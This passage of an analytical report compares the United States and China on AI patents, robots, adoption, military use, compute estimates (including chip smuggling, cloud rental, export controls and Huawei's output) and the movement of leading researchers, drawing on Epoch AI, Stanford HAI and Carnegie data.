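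Still, some evidence suggests that American patents matter more on average. In Stanford HAI's long-run data, only 19% of them have no citations, compared with 44% of Chinese patents. But American filings cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. This could mean that American inventors find Chinese work useful, or that citation practices differ between the two patent systems.

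### Robots

China installed nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025, and 59% of the world total. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China, so the country is strong in making robots as well as using them. The United States passed Japan that year to become the second-largest market, mostly because Japanese installations fell by 19%.

Ranking countries by robots per factory worker gives a very different order. South Korea has 1,220 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, Germany 449 and Japan 446. The United States ranks eighth, and China ranks lower because its factories employ so many people. The United States trails China in total installations and several allies in robot density.

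Robot counts are only an indirect measure of AI. An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves along at least three axes, and it may repeat the same weld without any software that learns. China's installed robots could become a larger advantage if AI makes such machines more adaptable, because its factories already have the equipment, engineers and suppliers to test new software.

### Use by firms and the public

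In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 90% of respondents in North America said their organisation used AI in at least one part of its work, compared with 91% in Europe and 88% in Greater China, which includes Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. North America's lead over Greater China fell from 13 percentage points in 2023 to seven in 2024 and two in 2025.

The gap was bound to narrow as both figures approached 100%, so the survey no longer distinguishes between the leaders. It also counts a company as using AI even if only one department uses a chatbot, and few companies were using AI agents widely in any department. The official American figure that Haag collected, 9.4% of firms, is about a tenth of McKinsey's.

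The United States trails in public use of generative AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, which placed the country 21st. The United Arab Emirates was first with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%, and France, the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea were also ahead of the United States. The exact rank means little, because Poland, three places lower, was only 0.3 percentage points behind, but the 16.5-point gap with France, at 47.8%, is too large to be explained by rounding.

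Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymous data from Windows computers and adjusts them for other devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia and parts of China. The Chinese figure of 15.4% for early 2025 is therefore less certain than the American one. The American estimate may be too low, since a survey that Stanford HAI cites found that 56% of American adults used generative AI by early 2026. If Microsoft's method misses a similar proportion of users in every country, the ranking could still be roughly right.

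The United States leads in producing AI, but Americans are not its heaviest users. A country can adopt AI quickly by buying it, as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have done, and gain much of the economic benefit without a frontier model of its own.

### Military use

None of these counts covers military use, on which there is little public evidence. The American armed forces have used AI to find objects in drone footage since Project Maven began in 2017. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Pentagon has moved faster with language models. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it gave its staff access to a chat service based on Google's Gemini.

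Chinese military doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports decisions and controls uncrewed weapons. The People's Liberation Army showed a range of drones and uncrewed vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and it requested systems using DeepSeek's models in some of its procurement notices that year. This evidence shows what the army wants or wishes others to see, but not how many systems are in service or how well they work.

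ASPI's research counts add only indirect evidence. China now has a high monopoly-risk rating in advanced robotics and autonomous systems. The Strategist links China's research strength to "civil–military fusion", the policy of putting civilian research to military use. Kahl and Mitre also saw this policy as a Chinese strength.

Many people doubt that a lead of a few months in models matters much to armed forces that take years to adopt a technology. They have to test a system, connect it to classified networks, buy equipment, train soldiers and rewrite tactics. If the United States reached some level of AI seven months before China but took 36 months to put it into service, while China took 24, China would have it in service five months earlier.

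Slow adoption does not by itself cancel a lead. China trails the United States by an average of about seven months on Epoch AI's index, and if both militaries took 36 months to adopt a system, American forces would still get it about seven months earlier. The lead would disappear only if China adopted faster, but cutting 36 months by a fifth would save about seven months, which would be enough. For weapons and logistics, faster procurement could therefore help the United States as much as a larger lead in models.

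Cyber operations are the main exception, because an attacker can use a new model the day it becomes available, without having to build vehicles or retrain a brigade. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the attackers broke into a small number of their targets.

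In mid-2026, British testers found that closed models had a lead of four to seven months in cybersecurity. That could be long enough to find and exploit many weaknesses before the other side has a similar tool. Defenders can use the same time to repair them, which is why selected organisations got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But the 2025 attackers were apparently working for China and using an American model, so in cyber operations a national lead in models is worth most while the country can keep its rivals from using them.

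## How much computing power does each country have, and what does it predict?

Since 2022, about seven times as much AI compute has been added in the United States as in China. Chinese models have usually trailed American ones by less than the roughly one year that the difference in compute alone would predict. The size of the American advantage depends on whether one counts the chips in a country, those its companies own or those they use. China's total is especially hard to estimate because smugglers brought in some of its chips and its companies rent others abroad.

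### Location, owner and user

Analysts add up chips of different strengths by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This method measures peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, networking and software.

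If an American cloud company installs 10,000 chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, the chips count towards Malaysia's total when counted by location, America's when counted by owner and China's when counted by user.

Epoch AI uses customs records to locate compute, which works well because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share of compute since 2022 is 72%, and its share of compute that arrived in the first half of 2026 was 78%. China's share since 2022 is about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. All other countries have the remaining 18%, and Europe may have about 5% of the total. China has 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

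China's share of computing power is smaller when measured by ownership. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with the equivalent of about five million H100s, or a quarter of the world's total, mostly in chips of its own design.

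Many leading developers own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use separately from ownership for five American developers.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
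| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the 20 million or so that chip companies had sold worldwide since 2022. The number of chips in use is the most relevant count for predicting who will build the best model, because a developer can train only on chips it has access to. But this count also includes chips used for work other than training, and OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve its products to customers.

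### How a Chinese count can put China first

A Chinese white paper puts China's share of computing power at 39% and the American share at 31%. China could rank ahead in such a count even if all the figures for China were accurate, because the shares depend on which machines the analyst includes and how thoroughly they count the rest of the world.

Some Chinese counts cover much more than AI chips. In 2021 a state-run think tank calculated that China had 135 exaflops of computing power, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. According to CSET's English translation of the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, the total included general-purpose servers, such as those that run websites and office software, but not personal computers or phones. Ordinary servers are spread more evenly across countries than advanced AI chips, so including them reduces the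 American share. A count based on sales of standard servers could also miss the chips that Google designs for itself, which totaled almost four million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

China's official figure for its own AI compute is close to Epoch AI's. China's National Data Administration put the total at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). An H100 performs about one petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic or two of 8-bit arithmetic, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations and 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.9 million, including smuggled chips.

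The disagreement is mainly about how much computing power everyone else has. Out of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, 1.6 million is 8%. For 1.6 million to be 39%, the world would have had about four million at the end of 2025, which is less than Google alone had.

Chinese estimates also differ from one another. In September 2026, Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimated that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, and he expected China's share to reach 30% by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Two months later, Liu Wenqiang, vice president of a Chinese industry research centre, forecast that China's AI computing capacity would approach 10,000 exaflops by 2030, or more than 90% of the country's total computing capacity.

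If both forecasts are right, the world will have about 37,000 exaflops in 2030, or 37 million H100s at 16 bits. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, on top of the 20 million already sold. By that count, the world would pass Wu and Liu's implied 2030 total in 2026, and 10,000 exaflops would be far less than 30% of the world's computing power in 2030.

China's computing capacity has recently grown much faster than Liu forecast. It reached 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026). World AI compute grew by a similar 160% in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so China's share would have stayed roughly the same.

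### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% probability that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this range by estimating the flow both where chips leave legal supply chains and where dealers sell them inside China.

For its supply-side estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI compiled indictments and press investigations covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of the total (with a range from 10% to 80%). The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

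For the dealers' side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024, for example, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median estimate for this side was 700,000. Epoch AI ran the calculations for both sides many times, drawing random values for every uncertain quantity, and averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the supply side.

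Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the 282,000 in the supply estimate. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent servers on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, but they appear to believe that most of the servers went there. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

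Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's but only weakly confirm it. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI borrowed parts of its dealer model from the Center's estimate, so an error there could affect all three.

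Trade records are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of computing power to price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. If smuggling explains the whole difference, this route carried more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total.

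In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on his testimony, valued the restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the Supermicro ratio, that would be about 560,000 H100-equivalents, again within Epoch AI's range.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings its share of the world total to about 9%, or 7% to 14% across the full range of estimates. Smuggling could therefore explain most of the difference between the 5% of compute that Chinese companies officially owned and the 10% that ended up in China.

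### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting them in foreign data centres. Until recently this was generally legal, unless the customer was on a sanctions list or planned a prohibited use.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates how much US compute is available to rent. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, about 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services. Subtracting the chips set aside for American frontier developers leaves about nine million. This is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent, not an estimate of what they do rent. If they rented a tenth of it, they would gain 900,000 H100-equivalents, almost half as much as China probably had at home.

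A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this route. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

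On average, the lag would grow by less than the delay. Suppose Moonshot made China's best models, released one every six months and always came equally close to the frontier on release day. If it released one every 12 months instead, the lag would be six months longer just before each release but only three months longer on average. Other Chinese developers could limit the increase by releasing their own models in between. The lag would grow further if Moonshot's models also became weaker.

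Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would return China to roughly where it was at the end of 2025, when it trailed by more than eight months on Epoch AI's index. Much depends on enforcement, since a data centre can hide its real customer behind another company, much as smugglers hide the destination of chips.

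### What export controls change

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied, including the H20, and China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s. In April 2025 the United States required a licence for the H20 as well. It eased the restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports itself. Around this time, the Chinese company Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI compute in China, at least on paper.

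Export restrictions greatly affect how much new compute each country gets. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a complete ban on chip sales to China in 2026, with no smuggling, would give the United States 31 times as much new AI compute as China. If Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A, a reduced version of its newest design, the United States would get less than four times as much. Chinese developers would pay only about 20% more for a B30A cluster than American developers pay for equally powerful machines.

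Sales of an older chip, the H200, could matter nearly as much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would also provide more compute than China probably had in total at the end of 2025.

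These estimates show how controls affect the supply of chips, but the effect of controls on models is harder to establish. Feith noted in a Hudson Institute piece that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. But scarcity also gives Chinese developers a strong reason to use chips more efficiently and to help Huawei improve its software, and it makes smuggling more profitable. Controls therefore probably slow China by less than the change in chip supply alone suggests.

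### Huawei's output

China's chip imports are restricted, so it depends on domestic chips, and Huawei is the leading designer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Within Epoch AI's margins of error, the share could be as high as 6%.

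High-bandwidth memory is the main shortage. Before Washington restricted its sale in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower type, and the rest rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

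If Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could produce just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Nvidia's output could be close to 100 million by then, so Huawei's would be about 1% of Nvidia's. This estimate leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei's published plans include no more of these chips through 2029, but it could change its plans if the high-bandwidth memory shortage continued. The 1% figure is therefore better treated as a pessimistic case than as a forecast of Huawei's total output.

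Other estimates for 2026 are even lower. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, which would put its starting point below 0.5% of that output. All three estimates show Huawei very far from matching American supply, though they use different definitions.

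Bogaart and colleagues describe Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, as one of China's largest, yet it has only about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI followed its construction in satellite images, looking for spinning fans and water vapour on the cooling towers to judge when each building started running. It expects the site to have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, less than a tenth of what OpenAI was using in 2025.

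Analysts can use satellite images to estimate the size of a known site, but not to count the sites they have missed. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China discloses little. According to Xinhua, China has 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

### The case that Chinese production will scale

The strongest argument that Chinese chip production will grow rapidly is based on factory capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls its figures conservative. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. The newest Ascend chip has two dies, each a single piece of silicon.

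If the total were 20 million dies, Huawei could make ten million chips, each with about half the computing power of an H100. That would be five million H100-equivalents a year, almost six times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 but only about a fifth of Nvidia's output.

But processors are useful only with enough memory, and phones and other products also need SMIC's advanced capacity. Epoch AI considered two ways around the memory shortage. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production instead grew very quickly through 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be a huge increase, but still at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

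Huawei looks stronger when compared on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, the total bandwidth of its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The two companies may already offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects far more chips into one fast system. It plans a unit with 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, although connections between distant chips may be slow.

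Chinese chips also have weaker software, though this disadvantage is harder to measure. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Many of these faults should be found and fixed as Chinese developers use the software more, so this disadvantage is likely to shrink sooner than the shortage of memory.

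The evidence favours Epoch AI's conclusion that Huawei won't catch Nvidia by 2030, since Huawei remains far behind even in the optimistic cases. The size of the gap is much less certain, and whether Huawei produces 1% or 18% of Nvidia's output could matter a great deal for China's models.

### From compute to months

A simple formula converts a compute advantage into a lag:

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

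R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it.

The leader must once have had as much effective compute as the follower has now, and the lag is the time since then. If the leader has four times as much and its total grows fourfold each year, it was at the follower's level one year ago. With the location figures, R is 72 divided by 10, or 7.2, so the lag is about 17 months if g is 4 and about ten months if g is 10.

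A current value of g has to be calculated from two estimates, one for the growth of computing power and one for efficiency. The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year that Epoch AI measured. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites Epoch AI research which found that the efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying the two growth rates gives a g of about 7.4, which implies a lag of 12 months.

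Both numbers are uncertain. The efficiency research is older than the hardware data, and its margin of error runs from a doubling every five months to one every 14. Holding hardware growth at 2.6-fold a year gives a lag of nine to 15 months across that range. The stock of hardware grew faster in earlier years, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and using that rate instead of the world's would give a g of about 11 and a lag of ten months.

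The table applies the formula to several compute ratios. The second row assumes that Chinese companies rent 900,000 H100-equivalents from the American stock.

| Compute ratio | What it represents | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 7.4 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | New compute in 2026 if B30A sales are allowed (upper limit) | 12 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 4.7 | Compute by location, adjusted for rented chips | 13 months | 9 months | 8 months |
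| 7.2 | Compute by location since 2022 | 17 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 31 | New compute in 2026 under a complete ban | 30 months | 21 months | 18 months |

The first and last rows use one year's new chips, so they show where the lag would head if the same policy continued, not its immediate level. But the stock changes quickly, because when it grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips less than a year old make up more than 60% of it.

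### Why China is closer than the formula predicts

The central estimate of 12 months is well above most observed lags, including the seven-month average on Epoch AI's index and CAISI's estimates of six and eight months for mid-2026. With g at 7.4, a seven-month lag would mean China had about a third of America's effective compute, rather than the seventh implied by a 12-month lag.

Rented chips could explain part of the difference, since the adjusted ratio lowers the prediction to nine months. Distillation could explain more of it, because it lets a follower reach the same level with less compute. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts saw other explanations too. Chinese developers may have found more efficient methods.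 The formula doesn't account for distillation or better methods, because it gives both countries the same efficiency on any given date.

National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute one developer can use for one model. Most American AI compute is either held by cloud companies, advertisers and other businesses or used to answer customers' requests. A Chinese developer that uses most of its chips for training could therefore come closer to the frontier than China's total suggests. But comparing developers instead of countries does not always favour China. The tenfold difference in compute spending between Anthropic and two Chinese developers combined would predict a lag of about 14 months.

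Other errors make the formula's estimate too low. Converting Huawei's chips to H100-equivalents probably overstates their performance in practice, so China's usable compute may be less than a tenth of the world's. Longer American delays before release would also bring the true lag closer to the formula's 12 months.

Compute alone cannot explain why China drew closer. China's lag on Epoch AI's index fell from 14 months in the spring of 2024 to about five in July 2026. With g, the yearly growth in effective compute, fixed at 7.4, the formula would require the American compute advantage to have shrunk from about tenfold to little more than twofold. Instead, Chinese companies' share of the world's compute was falling through 2025, and the American share of new compute rose in 2026. Faster growth in effective compute could shorten the lag without any change in the compute ratio, R, but with R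 at 7.2, a five-month lag would require growth of more than a hundredfold a year.

France, another follower, offers a rough check on the formula. Europe has about 5% of computing power and the United States has about 14 times as much, so the predicted lag is 16 months. In October 2026, the best model from the French company Mistral was at most about 14 months behind. The match may be partly luck, since Mistral controls only some of Europe's chips, but it suggests that the formula isn't always far off.

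The formula measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present compute. If the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, the follower will need longer than that to reach the leader's present level. For example, if Chinese effective compute grew fivefold a year, China would need about 15 months to reach today's American level, even though the United States passed China's present level only 12 months ago. Epoch AI's outlook for Huawei makes slower Chinese growth likely unless imports, smuggling or rented chips make up the difference. With slower growth, the ratio would rise well above seven. If China still stayed only a few months behind, the case that efficiency and copying can make up for scarce chips would be much stronger.

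## Where are the leading researchers, and where are they moving?

By 2025 more of the world's leading AI researchers worked in China than in the United States, according to the longest-running count. In 2019 the United States had more than five times as many as China. It still keeps most of the researchers it attracts, but fewer are arriving. China's lead in researchers has not yet produced better models than those made in the United States.

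### Counting conference authors

Most comparisons of talent start with people who publish at a selective conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, chose NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* classes each author by country of origin, graduate study and current work. Origin means the country of the first degree, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio counts as American by origin. A researcher with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing, a doctorate from Stanford and a job at Google in California counts as Chinese by origin and American by the other two measures.

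MacroPolo sampled 675 authors for 2019 and 867 for 2022, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, continued the series with more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explained that Carnegie's data come from career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the site that handles the conference's submissions. The large sample keeps chance errors small, but researchers who fill in a complete history may differ from those who don't.

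| NeurIPS | Papers accepted | First degree in China | Working in China | Working in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 46–47% | 27–28% | 42–46% |
| 2025 | 5,823 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

The 2022 figures are ranges because two Carnegie publications give different numbers. The American share fell by eight or 12 points in three years, depending on which is right.

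The United States' share can fall even as its number of researchers grows. If each country's share of papers matched its share of authors, American institutions produced about 840 NeurIPS papers in 2019 and 2,000 in 2025, while Chinese institutions went from about 160 to 2,400.

A second count also puts China ahead. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* found that, in a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, 37% of authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Co-authors often work in the same country, so the margin of error depends mainly on the number of papers. For 600 papers, it is about four points on each share, so a five-point lead could be due to chance, but Carnegie's much larger count makes that unlikely. China also led in 2026. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) described a global AI conference at which mainland China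 and Hong Kong together had more than half of the papers and the United States had about 32%.

Conference counts probably overstate China's strength, as other counts of papers do, because leading American companies publish so little. Chinese academics also often need conference papers to be promoted. Google topped Carnegie's ranking of institutions in 2022 and Peking University topped it in 2025, a change that may partly reflect Google publishing less.

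Broader counts differ even more. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Relative to population, the United States is slightly ahead, with about 4.1 per 100,000 people to China's 3.6. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States, almost 16 times Digital Science's U.S. figure. Its data come from another firm, Zeki, which finds people through their papers, data sets and models. Zeki doesn't cover China, so its count can't show which of the two countries has more researchers.

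### Home-grown and imported talent

The share of the world's leading researchers who work in China grew for two reasons that mattered about equally. Chinese universities educated more of these researchers, and the proportion of those graduates who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. If that proportion had stayed at 57%, China's share would have risen by about six points instead of 13 or 14.

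Carnegie's percentages imply that graduates of Chinese universities make up about 39 points of China's 41% share of leading researchers. The United States keeps 89% of its own graduates, but they are only 13% of all leading researchers, so they supply less than 12 points of its 34% share. About two-thirds of the leading researchers in the United States therefore took their first degree abroad. The Economist found that about 35% of leading researchers in the United States had a Chinese first degree, about the same share as had an American one.

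China has also tried to recruit foreign talent by introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants, but it still struggles to do so, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

### Who moved, and when

The figures so far are stocks, or the number of people in a place on a given date. Flows, the number who move during a period, can change long before stocks do.

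Carnegie reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729, but these figures include people who moved decades ago, not just those who moved that year. The American share of researchers' workplaces is 21 percentage points higher than its share of their first degrees, and 21% of just over 10,000 people is almost exactly the reported American gain. Carnegie's ratio of 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022, has the same limitation.

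The best-known finding on researcher flows in Stanford HAI's AI Index is that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States fell by 89% after 2017, with an 80% fall in the latest year alone, as Fortune (2026) reported. These percentages imply that arrivals were at about 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, then dropped to 11%.

The index's detailed section uses a different measure and starting point. It subtracts the authors and inventors who leave a country from those who move there, then averages the result over 12 months. On that measure, the American figure fell 92%, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean an annual net gain of about 3,900 people at the peak and 310 in 2025.

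Even the largest annual gain was less than 2% of the 220,520 researchers in the United States, so one bad year makes little difference. But ten years at the 2025 level instead of the 2022 level would leave the country with about 36,000 fewer researchers.

The 2025 fall may be smaller than it looks. Zeki identifies people from published work, which can appear long after they move, and it lacks data on China, the largest foreign source, so it may miss some arrivals. Departures from the United States are falling as well, according to Stanford HAI, so part of the change is a general decline in movement between countries. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) reported the same decline earlier. In 2022, 42% of leading researchers worked outside their home country, 13 percentage points fewer than in 2019.

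The best evidence on departures to China comes from following the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on the 100 Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

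The United States has been good at keeping researchers who had established themselves by 2019, but it is doing less well at attracting those who might have followed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite visa delays, suspicion of Chinese scientists and better jobs in China as reasons. Researchers who study abroad are also returning to China more often. By The Economist's count, 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

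### Allies and partners

South Korea and the United Kingdom each have about 4% of NeurIPS lead authors, the largest shares among American allies. The table's lead-author figures come from The Economist, and the other two columns come from Stanford HAI's report. Net movement is the monthly average multiplied by 12 and covers moves to and from all countries in the data, not only the United States.

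| Country | Share of lead authors, NeurIPS 2025 | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net movement in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.4% | 220,520 | +312 |
| South Korea | 4.2% | 5,960 | −21 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 34,370 | +62 |
| Germany | 3.6% | 48,520 | −29 |
| Singapore | 2.7% | 6,610 | −31 |
| Canada | 2.4% | 31,450 | −85 |
| France | 1.8% | 18,820 | +1 |
| Australia | 1.5% | 14,540 | −21 |
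| Japan | 1.3% | 6,280 | 0 |
| India | 0.5% | 50,460 | −203 |

South Korea does far better on conference papers than on Zeki's count, while India does far worse. Carnegie supports a high ranking for South Korea, which keeps 77% of its graduates and whose technical university, KAIST, was third in the world in 2025. Several small countries have more researchers per person than the United States, which has 65 per 100,000 people. Switzerland and Singapore each have about 110.

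Over the long run, Europe and India have lost researchers to the United States. In 2019, 11% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from Europe and another 11% had one from India. Europe keeps only 60% of the researchers it educates. The yearly figures don't show where people went, so it is harder to tell whether these losses continue. In Stanford HAI's data, the United Kingdom gained more people in 2025 than any other country except the United States, so it at least is not losing researchers overall.

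One chapter of Stanford HAI's report describes India as changing from an exporter of talent into a country that absorbs it, but another shows India with the largest net loss of talent in 2025. Both could be right if India's losses are shrinking. Carnegie found that a smaller share of Indian-educated researchers worked in the United States than in 2022.

### The people behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek's papers name their authors, so outsiders can check how much this leading Chinese developer has benefited from American training. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published an analysis of the 356 people behind the company's seven main papers. The institution could establish where 271 of them had studied or worked.

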